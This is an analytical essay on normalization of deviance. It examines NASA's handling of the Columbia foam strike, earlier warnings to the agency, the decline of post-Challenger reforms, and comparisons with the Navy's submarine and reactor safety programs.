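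On January 21 the whole team agreed to ask for pictures from outside NASA. Rocha, its co-chair, wrote to his superiors in the engineering directorate at Johnson that without better images, the team's answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". He asked whether NASA could "petition (beg)" another agency for help. The same day, a United Space Alliance manager whose employees were on the team asked Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration at Johnson, what it would take to get pictures. Austin phoned the Defense Department but told the officer that he was only gathering information.

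Hale acted on Page's original request the next morning by phoning a military representative at Kennedy. U.S. Strategic Command began identifying equipment that could photograph Columbia, but NASA canceled the effort within 90 minutes.

Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, the senior managers responsible for the flight. When Austin told her about the calls, she asked several managers and a flight director whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and she later said publicly that she had not known its members wanted pictures. She cancelled the military's work, which in effect ended all three requests.

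The Board obtained notes in which someone recorded her reasoning that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". She also worried that turning the orbiter to expose the wing would interrupt experiments. The Board found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its contractors had tried to find out how good the pictures would be or what they would cost.

NASA had more chances to get pictures of Columbia. On January 23 a Mission Control representative offered to pursue the request for Rocha, but he declined because he thought the program's managers would have to support it. She still raised his concern with a flight director, who checked and then wrote that he considered it "a dead issue". On January 29 a senior official at headquarters accepted an offer of military pictures, but only as a low priority that must not interfere with other work, and nobody took any pictures.

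### Proving that the shuttle was unsafe

After the cancellation, a United Space Alliance manager told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". The team discussed this on January 22 and concluded that its need was important but that it could not call it mandatory. Most team members shrugged when the Board later asked them what the term meant.

Before a launch, engineers had to show that the shuttle was safe, but with Columbia in orbit, they had to show that it was unsafe before managers would help them investigate. To do that, they needed the picture of the damage that they were asking for.

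The managers had confused two decisions that need very different amounts of evidence. NASA would have needed good reason to think the wing had a hole in it before cutting the mission short or sending a rescue, but a reasonable chance that a photograph would change what it did next was enough to justify taking one. An unprecedented strike at an unknown spot surely met that standard, unless nothing could be done about the damage. The case against a photograph therefore depended on Ham's belief that nothing could be done, which no one checked.

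Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and reminding his superiors of the NASA safety posters that read "If it's not safe, say so". He printed the message and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, even though he thought the slogan applied. He later explained that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

Managers argued after the accident that engineers with a safety concern had a duty to raise it. This argument has some merit, since the team never told them that Columbia was in danger. The Board answered that leaders had a corresponding and perhaps greater duty to give engineers a workable way to be heard. Team members told investigators that they feared ridicule if they contradicted the program's view.

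### From the briefing to the minutes

The team presented its results at 7 a.m. on January 24 to Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering support office for the flight. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The presenters stressed that they did not know where the debris had hit and had used Crater far outside its database. One of six cases was unfinished. Still, they concluded that their analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue. They had considered a slide about the need for pictures but dropped it. According to the Board, the headings and bullet sizes on the key chart emphasized what managers already believed.

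An hour later, McCormack summarized the results aloud for the Mission Management Team, without the charts. He called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and reported that there could be significant tile damage but no burn-through. In the Board's own transcript, he tells the managers that "obviously there is a lot of uncertainty in all this" and mentions the size of the debris, where it hit and the angle, so the Board was not quite right to write that the uncertainties dropped out at this point. But he didn't say that the team had applied the formula to a piece hundreds of times too large for it, so the managers could have taken his remark as an engineer's usual caution.

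Ham replied that no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, and asked whether the worst outcome would be replacing tiles. McCormack agreed. No one asked a technical question. The log entry written afterwards recorded the conclusion that there was no apparent safety-of-flight issue, and the official minutes, which Ham signed, did not mention the debris.

The night before the meeting, a flight director had already e-mailed Columbia's commander and pilot about the strike in case a reporter brought it up. He wrote that it was otherwise "not even worth mentioning" and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

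On January 26, Rocha's team finished analyzing the last case, a hit on the landing gear door, and again found no safety-of-flight issue. Two engineers elsewhere in NASA were worried enough about the landing gear to arrange after-hours simulations of a landing with two flat tires, but their concerns never reached the Mission Management Team.

On February 1, hot gas entered the left wing during re-entry. Mission Control first saw signs of trouble at 8:54 a.m. Eastern time, when it lost four temperature sensors in that wing. Columbia broke up over Texas about six minutes later.

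### The test and the rescue study

Many people at NASA still doubted that foam could break an RCC panel. Engineers at Marshall insisted that the piece could not have been larger than 855 cubic inches, and NASA kept relying on Crater. So the Board helped design a test. Southwest Research Institute used a nitrogen-powered gun to fire blocks of the same kind of foam at a replica of the leading edge fitted with panels that had flown on other orbiters. Each block measured 19 by 11.5 by 5.5 inches and weighed 1.67 pounds.

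The first RCC panel, from position 6 on the wing, developed a 5.5-inch crack, which probably would not have let in enough hot gas to do serious damage. By then, sensor data and melted metal on the wreckage pointed to panel 8. The team fired a block at a panel 8 from Atlantis at 777 feet per second (about 530 miles per hour). The block made a hole roughly 16 by 17 inches.

A block of that weight and speed carries about 15,700 foot-pounds of energy, more than two million times the 0.006 foot-pounds in the original design requirement. The RCC was far tougher than the requirement, but not tough enough to withstand that much energy. The test refuted the belief that foam was too light to break the panel. It could not establish the exact size of the hole in Columbia, because the investigators angled the block to hit with its long edge, which increased the local force.

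The Board also had NASA study whether it could have saved the crew. The study assumed that managers asked for pictures by the third day of the flight, found them inconclusive and ordered a spacewalk that revealed the damage on the fifth day. If the crew had limited their activity, the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin would have lasted until February 15. Technicians working around the clock could have had Atlantis ready by February 10 without skipping any necessary tests. Four astronauts would have flown it to Columbia, whose crew would have crossed over in spacesuits.

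The alternative was to fill the hole with scraps of metal and a bag of water that would freeze in place, then have the crew bail out before landing. NASA rated this repair as high risk and assumed a 6-inch hole, much smaller than the one in the test.

The Board considered the rescue challenging but feasible if nothing went wrong with Atlantis and managers knew about the damage before the seventh day. Ham cancelled the request for pictures on the seventh day. The Board's study benefited from hindsight, and managers during the flight would have had to risk four more astronauts on a shuttle whose tank had the same foam problem. Even so, the study undermines the argument that pictures were useless because nobody could have acted on them.

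### The night before Challenger

The Board compared these discussions with the Challenger teleconference. Both began with something outside past experience. Both times, managers asked for proof of danger that the engineers could not supply, partly because NASA had not done the tests. Before Challenger's launch, Roger Boisjoly could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". At the end of that teleconference, a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. Ham also asked for questions on January 24, and the engineers who still wanted pictures asked none.

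The settings were very different, however. The Challenger discussion involved 34 people in three places and lasted from 8:45 to 11:15 p.m. one evening. They had no procedure for it, so they fell back on the formal style of a Flight Readiness Review. The foam discussion went on for more than a week by e-mail, by phone and in scattered meetings, and the Debris Assessment Team alone was about as large as the whole Challenger group. Program rules called for the Mission Management Team to meet daily, but it met five times in 16 days. The engineers' doubts went unresolved in both the rigid format and the loose one, so the form of the meeting probably isn't the main explanation.

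The engineers were also in a different position. In 1986 they at first clearly recommended against launching, and managers could have kept the crew safe by waiting. In 2003 the crew was already in orbit and had to come down somehow, and the engineers were asking for information. Someone who had learned from Challenger never to overrule an engineer who says "stop" might not have realized that the lesson applied to a request for a photograph.

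### What a manager who knew the term would have seen

Such a manager would have had several reasons for alarm. The strike had been officially labeled out-of-family, and ramp foam had come off on at least two of the last three flights. About an hour after the military stood down, Ham asked by e-mail whether NASA could say that lost foam could never endanger the orbiter because of its low density. Austin replied that afternoon, beginning with "NO" and listing the RCC panels among the critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom the managers trusted, wrote that a large enough piece could burn a hole through the skin and destroy the vehicle, though he expected only a shallow gouge this time. The managers therefore knew that foam could kill a crew, and someone trained to distrust precedent might have asked why anyone was so sure that this piece would not.

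But managers found the precedent persuasive. By January 20 a manager had written in the log that the debris looked similar in size to the piece from STS-112. Two days later, a safety manager at Johnson told a colleague from headquarters that he had heard the strike was "in-family". On January 24 Ham remarked, "We've seen pieces of this size before haven't we?" She had some basis for this, since STS-50 had lost a ramp piece 26 inches long and landed safely. But the STS-112 piece had missed the wing, and managers did not examine that difference. Knowing the term "normalization of deviance" would not have prompted them to check where the foam landed.

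Ham's e-mail is the closest thing to a test of whether knowing the term would have helped. She called the rationale for accepting foam "lousy" on January 21, the day before she cancelled the pictures, but she was thinking about whether the problem would delay the next launch. Someone who had learned the general pattern might have gone on to ask what else rested on that rationale, including the assumption that Columbia was fine. The term probably couldn't have contributed more than that. Given an expert's reassurance and a tight schedule, Ham would probably still have treated the foam as a familiar problem.

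A rule requiring an inspection after any suspected hit on the wing would have applied whether or not anyone recognized the danger. Atlantis's crew had made such an inspection in 1988, and the Board recommended one early in every future mission. Still, NASA might not have followed the rule. It already had a procedure that called for a Tiger Team after an out-of-family event, but nobody insisted on one, even though United Space Alliance correctly classified the strike as out-of-family on the second day.

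## What NASA had been told before Columbia

Everyone who handled the foam strike in January 2003 knew about Challenger. We need to know what else NASA knew before we can use Columbia to judge whether naming normalization of deviance helps. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reviewed more than 50 earlier reports on the agency and its shuttles. In some, outside experts warned that NASA would probably lose another orbiter, or that its safety offices were too weak to object. At least one review team explicitly told NASA that it was accepting risks because nothing had gone wrong yet. But there is no sign that NASA taught its engineers or managers the general pattern, under Vaughan's term or any other.

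### The warnings from 1986 to 1996

The Rogers Commission's report to President Reagan in June 1986 described the O-ring decisions and suggested that NASA's managers had forgotten, "partly because of past success", that the shuttle was still in its research and development phase. Feynman added an appendix on the shuttle's reliability, repeating his complaint that NASA treated safe flights as proof of safety. A close reader at NASA could have found most of Vaughan's idea in these volumes ten years before she named it.

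In 1988 the management scholars William Starbuck and Frances Milliken argued in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* that success encourages organizations to keep trimming their safety margins. The paper appeared in an academic journal, and nothing indicates that anyone in the shuttle program read it.

*Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report on organizational causes, reprints two other warnings, both about the odds of losing a shuttle. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote in 1989 that if the shuttle was 98 percent reliable, NASA had an even chance of losing an orbiter within 34 flights. A committee chartered by the White House and led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine wrote in 1990 that NASA was "likely to lose another Space Shuttle in the next several years", probably before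 it had finished its planned space station. NASA lost Columbia twelve years later, when the station was still unfinished.

Vaughan's book followed in 1996. She later recalled that in its last paragraph she had predicted another accident because NASA was reproducing the organizational causes of the first one as she wrote.

### The pins in the engine

The warning closest to Vaughan's idea came from inside the agency. In July 1999, during the launch of STS-93, a damaged wire short-circuited, and a metal pin flew out of a main engine's injector and ruptured part of the nozzle. The shuttle reached orbit anyway. Rothenberg, NASA's head of space flight, responded by asking Henry McDonald, the director of its Ames Research Center, to lead an independent review (Rothenberg, 2000, *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team Report*).

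McDonald's team delivered its findings to Rothenberg in March 2000. The team wrote in NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) that the program "must rigorously guard against the tendency to accept risk solely because of prior success".

Their main example was the pins used in engine repairs. Liquid oxygen enters the engine through small tubes called posts, and workers took a faulty post out of service by plugging it with a pin. Nineteen pins had come out in ground tests, all but one of them the first time the engine fired after the repair. The obvious precaution was to fire a repaired engine on the ground before flying it, but the program didn't always do this. It classed pinning as a "standard repair", which kept senior managers from seeing it, and none of the earlier ejections had ruptured a nozzle. STS-93 was the seventh mission to fly with untested pins. The first six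 had flown without trouble, which the team thought had created a false sense of security.

The team also searched NASA's problem-reporting databases for the pins and found only three of ten known cases. It estimated that a pin had about a one in ten chance of coming out, and thought complete records might have made someone question flying an untested pin.

This repeated the O-ring sequence in another part of the shuttle. Rothenberg's office had a written account of it, including a recent example in which nobody died, two and a half years before managers declined to treat the foam loss on STS-112 as an anomaly.

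The warning had limits, however. The team had no time to examine the external tank in depth and suggested that another group do so. The sentence about prior success in the team's report was one point among nine broad issues and dozens of recommendations. In its public response, NASA accurately emphasized that the team had endorsed further flights once the agency dealt with the most urgent recommendations, and that the team was impressed by the workforce. NASA also stopped shrinking its staff around this time and asked for money to make the shuttle safer, although it cut its five-year plan for upgrades by a third between the 2002 and 2003 budget requests.

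### Whether anyone at NASA had read the book

The best evidence is *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006), her account of the year after the accident. She testified to the Board on April 23, 2003. John Logsdon, a Board member who directed a space policy institute, said that other organizations had used her book to improve their safety programs, and asked whether NASA had ever invited her to speak or consult. She replied that everybody seemed to have called, "but NASA never called". After her testimony, copies of the book began appearing on desks at NASA headquarters and at the Johnson, Kennedy and Marshall centers.

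This doesn't prove that nobody at NASA had read Vaughan's book. Current and former NASA engineers wrote to her after the accident, and many of her correspondents had read the book earlier, though she doesn't say which ones. But a few engineers who have read a 500-page monograph on their own can't do much if their colleagues have never heard of its argument.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found little formal teaching about past failures at NASA. The agency had not used any of its accidents to train new engineers or future managers, and program managers did not have to use its database of lessons learned. Senior NASA managers did attend a seminar on Challenger, but the Navy's reactor program gave it.

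NASA was therefore at the lowest degree of awareness, *lesson known*, although some senior officials had received an accurate description of the general pattern. Columbia is strong evidence that remembering an accident isn't enough to prevent a similar one. It is also some evidence that a sentence in a report to headquarters isn't enough, though nobody has established how many of the managers who accepted the foam loss in October 2002 had read McDonald's findings. We can learn much less from Columbia about what would happen if an organization taught the term to the people who review anomalies, because NASA had not tried that.

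A name may add nothing to a clear sentence, in which case an agency that disregarded the sentence would have disregarded the name too. But a name is supposed to be easier to remember and use in a meeting, and few people at a Flight Readiness Review will quote an executive summary from two years earlier.

### What happened to the reforms

After Challenger, NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster joint and return to flight. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that NASA also reexamined how each part could fail and opened every level of the Flight Readiness Review to engineers, who had previously attended only the lower ones. It brought astronauts into management and had them join in signing the final launch approval. It moved control of the shuttle program from Johnson to headquarters to stop the centers from keeping problems to themselves.

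NASA never fully carried out the Rogers Commission recommendation that mattered most for foam, which was to create a safety office independent of the shuttle program, with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986, but each center kept its own safety organization. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out that those organizations got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, but NASA didn't change the funding.

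By 2003 the shuttle program was in effect buying safety services from the people who judged it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that one official at Johnson ran the center's shuttle safety division, served as the program's safety manager and represented headquarters at important points in the process. Before each launch he organized a safety review that covered his own work. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation had proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch, which would have let someone outside the program stop a flight. NASA had not adopted the proposal when Columbia flew.

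NASA reversed other reforms to save money. In 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, it set out to cut the shuttle's costs by 3 to 5 percent a year, partly because people thought it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission by adding too many layers of inspection. Daniel Goldin, who became NASA's administrator in 1992, cut much further. In 1994 he told an audience that he thought warnings about the cuts' effect on shuttle safety were "a bunch of crap". Between 1993 and 2002 the shuttle workforce fell from 30,091 to 17,462, and the number of NASA employees in it fell from 3,781 to 1,718.

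A committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, justified this policy in March 1995. It called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended that NASA hand operations to a single company, supervise it less and shrink the safety organization "without reducing safety". NASA's own Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel replied that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". That summer José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton objecting to the removal of government engineers who double-checked the contractors' work. He called the cuts the biggest threat to crews since Challenger.

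NASA signed the contract with United Space Alliance in October 1996. The company took over many inspections, and NASA eliminated more than half of the points where a government inspector had to check the work. That year Goldin also moved the program's management back to Johnson. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle program at headquarters, argued that this restored the flawed arrangement from before Challenger, and he resigned when Goldin went ahead. O'Connor returned in 2002 as associate administrator for safety. The holder of that post questioned the case for flying with the foam problem that October.

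From 2001, the program no longer required Boeing to analyze hazards across the whole shuttle, only within each subsystem. Foam from the tank breaking the orbiter's wing is a hazard that crosses subsystems, so analysts studying either part alone could easily miss it.

NASA's leaders made these choices under constraints set by the White House and Congress, which cut the shuttle's budget until it had lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade and required the human spaceflight budget to absorb the space station's overruns. Vaughan blames the Rogers Commission for part of what followed. The commission told NASA to match its flight rate to its resources, even though outsiders set those resources. It named neither the budget decisions nor NASA's culture as a cause, so the agency had no instruction to fix them.

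### Trend analysis on paper

The record seems contradictory on whether NASA tracked trends. According to Vaughan, NASA set up data systems and trend analysis after Challenger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in a chapter she wrote, found that NASA still had no systematic procedure for identifying and monitoring trends.

McDonald's review suggests how both could be true. NASA had many databases, but it was hard to find trends in them. Ten engineers and three inspectors spent a week reading individual problem reports to learn which kinds of wire damage occurred in which parts of the shuttle. The records were also split among three centers. Marshall tracked problems with the tank, Johnson tracked design problems and unfamiliar problems with the orbiter, and Kennedy's system held mostly defects and familiar problems. A single foam strike could therefore leave one record at Marshall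 for the missing foam and others at Kennedy for the broken tiles. Someone checking whether NASA had followed the Rogers Commission's recommendations could point to the databases, even though nobody could use them to see quickly how often the bipod ramp had failed.

### How the in-family label hid the foam

NASA had introduced the distinction between in-family and out-of-family problems to help it set priorities, since its list of critical items alone contained 5,396 entries.

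According to McDonald's team, NASA was responsible for resolving out-of-family problems and reviewed them formally, while the contractor dealt with in-family ones. Reports of in-family problems went on a website, where reviewing them was voluntary. The classification could depend on technicians' judgment, with little oversight from engineers or safety staff. Some of the people who had to apply the distinction at the plant in Palmdale, California, told the team they had never liked or really understood it. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had already expressed concern about the definition in 1995.

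Even if everyone had understood the label, it would still have been flawed, because it sorted problems by how familiar they were, and a problem becomes more familiar each time it recurs. That is reasonable for a worn seal whose effects are always the same, but the next piece of foam could be larger or hit a more critical spot. As the strikes accumulated, responsibility for foam shifted toward the people least able to stop a launch, even though the worst possible outcome had not changed. Sorting problems by their worst plausible consequence would have avoided this, although NASA would still have had to decide which of its thousands of critical items to look at first.

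### Reforms as reassurance

In September 2001 William Readdy, then a deputy associate administrator, told Congress that NASA had cut the shuttle's risk "by more than a factor of five". The safe flights since Challenger were weak evidence for this. If the shuttle had been only 98 percent reliable throughout, as the Office of Technology Assessment had supposed in 1989, NASA would still have had a 17 percent chance of completing the 87 missions between the two accidents without a loss (0.98 to the 87th power). Counting both accidents, NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or 1.8 percent, close to the 2 percent implied by the 1989 figure.

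NASA's officials remained confident even after the accident. In early briefings, they told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem. After Vaughan testified, a NASA associate administrator phoned her and spent two hours denying that the Columbia and Challenger accidents had anything in common. As evidence, he cited the changes made since Challenger, which he had overseen. He later admitted he had been wrong. Nothing suggests he was insincere. He knew the history of Challenger better than most people, and it made him more confident because he also knew how much NASA had done in response.

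### Doubts about the Board's account

Much of the argument that NASA repeated its mistake relies on the Board's report, and the Board did not reach Vaughan's conclusions independently. Gehman, its chairman, read her book two weeks after the accident, before he had appointed the last members, and recommended it to the others. The outline for the three chapters on organizational causes followed the three parts of her explanation of Challenger. She advised the group studying the foam decisions, joined the staff that summer and wrote the chapter comparing the accidents. In that chapter, the Board rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette in favor of her view.

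The process included some checks. Gehman at first objected that history was "a scene setter, not a cause", and he accepted Vaughan's chapter only after she had drafted it. Thirteen readers went through it line by line for four hours. The group studying foam also examined technical faults for which NASA had stopped flying in the same years, so it wasn't collecting only cases that fit. In April 2003, Vaughan told the Board that she had found no sign that production pressure directly affected the decisions about Columbia, as it had for Challenger. She changed her mind after an investigator brought new evidence. Still, investigators who already have a theory are more likely to look for the evidence it lacks than for evidence against it.

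Arjen Boin and Denis Fischbacher-Smith made a broader version of this objection in a 2011 article on the disaster, arguing that the theory of failure that investigators start with shapes their verdict on an organization. In a 2008 article, Boin and Paul Schulman had already criticized the Board for measuring NASA against high-reliability theory, which holds that well-designed organizations can run dangerous technologies almost without accidents. The Board had called the theory "extremely useful in describing the culture that should exist" in human spaceflight. Boin and Schulman argued that NASA's human spaceflight program had never been a high-reliability organization and could not be one, so falling short of that standard did not show that its culture was broken.

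Their criticism weakens the Board's general verdict on NASA's culture more than its findings on foam. Managers failed to meet NASA's own standards on debris and accepted risk, whatever theory the investigators preferred. The accident rate also casts doubt on the verdict about culture, since a shuttle fleet that is 98 percent reliable will lose two orbiters in about a hundred flights even if its managers are careful. But that wouldn't make Columbia's loss unavoidable, because NASA could have tested a wing panel by firing foam at it at any time in the previous twenty years.

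The weakest part of the Board's explanation may be its emphasis on budget cuts and contracting out. NASA had made its main decisions to tolerate foam loss by 1993, when more than 30,000 people still worked on the shuttle and United Space Alliance did not exist. The deepest cuts came later and may have made NASA less likely to reconsider those decisions, but they can't explain why it made them.

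## The Navy's submarine and reactor programs

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board faulted NASA for teaching its engineers too little about past failures and cited two Navy programs as better examples. SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, is meant to keep seawater out of submarines and ensure they can surface if it gets in. Naval Reactors is responsible for every nuclear reactor on the Navy's ships. By 2003 it had been teaching its staff about Challenger for seven years, partly from Vaughan's book, and it had never had a reactor accident. This is probably the strongest evidence that teaching people about normalization of deviance is associated with a good safety record.

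### How SUBSAFE works

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction of the sinking. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the testing didn't delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those tested were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints on the ship. At least one probably burst and flooded the engine room. Spray shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice in the air lines kept the crew from emptying the ballast tanks fast enough to rise.

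The Navy restricted how deep its submarines could dive and created SUBSAFE within two months. Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea, officials certify it by checking its design, materials, fabrication and testing against written requirements. They accept only signed records, such as weld forms and test results, and cannot certify the submarine without them, however good the work was. Anyone who later opens a certified part has to document that it was properly restored. If a submarine misses a required inspection, the Navy can forbid it to submerge.

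A program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a separate engineering office owns the technical requirements, and a third office audits compliance. The manager can choose among options the engineers consider acceptable but can't relax a requirement without their approval. The Navy changed the requirements 37 times in the program's first 11 years. All three offices are represented when the manager presents a submarine for certification, and any of them can stop the process until its objection is resolved.

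The Navy also writes requirements that a submarine can meet. NASA and the Navy began comparing their safety practices in August 2002, and NASA (2003) described its own requirements as closer to goals, saying it expected projects to miss some of them and get signed waivers for those. People can only notice a departure from a standard if they normally meet it, and the shuttle almost never met its rule against shedding debris.

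### How Naval Reactors works

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. Bowman (2003) explained in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* that the law now gives the director an eight-year term and responsibility for the reactors from design to disposal. In 2003 there were 103 reactors, and 25 people at headquarters reported directly to the director.

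Engineers at Naval Reactors make technical decisions by letter. Someone who wants to approve a change drafts a reply to the laboratory that proposed it and sends copies to every specialist whose field it touches, with a pink copy for the director. The specialists have to agree or settle their objections with the author. If they can't, those who disagree write a dissent and the director hears both sides. The laboratories must also record dissenting opinions in their proposals and explain why they didn't follow them. If nobody disagrees, managers must make sure that someone has examined the question critically. Under this rule, Linda Ham would have had to do so when nobody objected at her meeting about the foam.

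Small problems go up the hierarchy too. In 1991 federal auditors read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports from the program's land-based prototype reactors. Most were trivial, such as blown fuses and loose wires. At NASA, the "in-family" label made familiar problems less likely to go up the hierarchy.

### What the Navy taught

The Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, one of the two laboratories that design the reactors, has run a three-hour seminar called "The Challenger Accident Re-examined" since 1996. By May 2003 it had given the seminar 143 times to more than 5,000 people in the program, an average of about 35 per session. Instructors explain how the O-rings failed and what decisions led to the launch, then the group discusses the lessons.

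NASA emphasizes engineering lessons and the need to seek out dissent when it describes the seminar, but says little about standards slipping from one launch to the next, which is the core of Vaughan's argument. So these 5,000 people knew the Challenger story well, but had not necessarily learned to recognize normalization of deviance in a pump or a valve. The seminar falls somewhere between the *lesson known* and *term taught* degrees of awareness.

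SUBSAFE's yearly training is mandatory and more emotional. According to Sullivan, employees watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened. The training gives people a reason to take the paperwork seriously, but it doesn't teach them much about how careful engineers come to accept a bad joint.

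Unlike the Navy, NASA had no formal, recurring training in safety-critical decisions for its program managers, as it acknowledged in July 2003. Senior NASA managers attended the Navy's Challenger seminar on May 15, 2003, more than three months after Columbia was lost. NASA (2002) had already suggested teaching from well-known NASA and Navy failures. That report reached the agency's administrator on December 20, 2002, and Columbia lifted off 27 days later. After the accident, the team that had studied the Navy proposed mandatory training that would include recognizing the "creep" of technical requirements, an idea very close to Vaughan's normalization of deviance.

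### How good the records are

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost 13 more by 2003. It lost only one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and was not SUBSAFE-certified. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine.

This record is impressive, but the old average includes submarines from the primitive boats of the First World War to nuclear ones, and losses would presumably have fallen anyway as designs improved. SUBSAFE also deals only with flooding and recovery from it, so its record doesn't cover fires or weapons, which other Navy programs handle.

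The Board reported that Naval Reactors had more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. With *n* = 5,500, the formula used for the foam risk gives an upper limit of about 0.054 percent per reactor-year at 95 percent confidence, or one accident every 1,800 reactor-years. With 103 reactors running, that would mean an accident about every 18 years. The true risk may be far lower, but even a record this long can't show that by itself.

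The comparison depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The Board also noted that nuclear-powered warships had traveled 127 million miles, while the shuttles had traveled some 420 million. With two shuttles lost, that is one loss per 210 million miles. At that rate, the Navy would have had a better than even chance of traveling its 127 million miles without an accident. But miles are a poor measure for a vehicle that covers five of them a second and faces most of its danger during launch and re-entry, so these figures don't show that the shuttle was about as safe as a naval reactor. Reactor-years are a better measure, but they have no obvious equivalent for the shuttle, which had spent only about three years in orbit in total.

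Houston, a later director of Naval Reactors, told the Senate that the program had preserved its record of safe operation.

### Whether the teaching explains the records

Most of Naval Reactors' safety record predates both the Challenger seminar and Vaughan's book, so neither can have produced it. The program had gone 48 years without a reactor accident before the seminar began. With roughly a hundred reactors in service, the seven years that followed account for perhaps 700 or 800 of its 5,500 reactor-years. The program also taught its staff about other accidents, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so a general habit of studying failures may have helped for longer. But an organization that is already careful is also more likely to spend three hours studying someone else's disaster, so the teaching may partly result from the same care that produced the good record.

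SUBSAFE offers a better test, because its standards did slip. In 1984 the Navy ordered a review of the whole program, and in 1985 it set up the independent office that now audits it. The auditors found discrepancies, and several incidents raised doubts about the quality of the work. A group of senior experts then examined the program from 1986 to 1988. According to Sullivan, the reviews found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" and that people were starting to treat standards as goals.

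That is normalization of deviance in almost every respect, and the Navy caught it before losing a certified submarine. According to Sullivan, Challenger's loss in January 1986 "added impetus", so knowing about another organization's accident apparently helped. But the review had started two years earlier, and Vaughan had not yet introduced her term. The episode is good evidence that audits work, and some evidence that studying other organizations' recent accidents helps. It is also a warning about relying on memory, since Thresher had sunk only about twenty years before.

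The Board gave most of the credit to technical authority that is independent of program managers, which NASA later tried to copy. This explanation fits SUBSAFE well but Naval Reactors less well. NASA's team concluded that Naval Reactors was organized more like the shuttle program than like SUBSAFE, because it settled technical disputes within its own chain of command. Its safety section had no special veto, and the director was ultimately responsible for both the technical requirements and the program. But its technical managers could refuse to agree with a project officer, and the director would personally hear the dispute. Perhaps an organization can do without a separate authority if its director is an engineer who stays for eight years and reads the pink copies, though that is harder to copy than an organization chart.

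The Board's third model, the Aerospace Corporation, supports the case for independent checks. It is a nonprofit with no stake in cost or schedule, and it verifies that the Air Force's rockets are ready to launch. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches Aerospace had verified, against 14.6 percent for commercial ones, and didn't mention any training on past disasters. The comparison is crude, since the two groups may have flown different rockets and the Air Force may have paid for more care.

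Steadier funding probably helped the Navy too, though its programs also came under pressure. In the 1990s submarine construction fell from five a year to one every two years, and in 2003 Sullivan was worried about having enough engineers. But the Navy and shuttle programs differed in what managers could cut. NASA found SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure and summed up the reason as "no certification, no submarine". The shuttle program had to make some of its savings by cutting inspections and safety staff.

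The technology may matter even more. By 2003 the Navy had built 27 reactor designs and could use its experience with each to correct the next. The reactors are largely self-regulating and designed to fail slowly, which gives operators time to respond. The shuttle had one basic design and only 113 flights, and many of its failures could kill the crew within seconds or minutes. These differences explain much of Naval Reactors' record but less of SUBSAFE's, since NASA's team judged that submarines, like shuttles, can fail quickly and catastrophically.

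A rule that lets people stop work is also easier to keep when stopping disrupts less, as it does on a submarine. The Navy can limit how deep a submarine dives until someone has checked a doubtful part, and the submarine can still do some of its work. A shuttle could not fly halfway to orbit, so NASA's managers had to choose between accepting a problem and losing the launch.

### The falsified tests and the 2017 collisions

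A weakness of SUBSAFE's reliance on signed records is that people can lie in them. From 1985 to 2017, according to the Justice Department, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the results of strength and toughness tests on more than 240 batches of steel cast for submarine hulls. The metallurgist, who pleaded guilty in 2021, thought the Navy's requirement to test the steel at −100°F was stupid.

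This was fraud, not normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense, since the metallurgist knew the rule and hid the violation. But as with normalization of deviance, the safety record did not reveal the problem, because the Navy used substandard castings for decades without losing a submarine to them. The fraud began in the year the Navy set up its independent audit office, and it came to light only when another foundry employee noticed altered test cards. Retesting samples of the steel might have exposed it, but teaching the shipyards about Thresher every year could not have.

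The surface fleet did normalize deviance. In June and August 2017, the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collided with merchant ships in the western Pacific, and 17 sailors died. Federal auditors found that 37 percent of the training certifications for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired by June 2017. Commanders had kept the ships at sea by approving plans to manage the missing training. The Navy's review concluded that the risks had built up gradually until people no longer recognized them.

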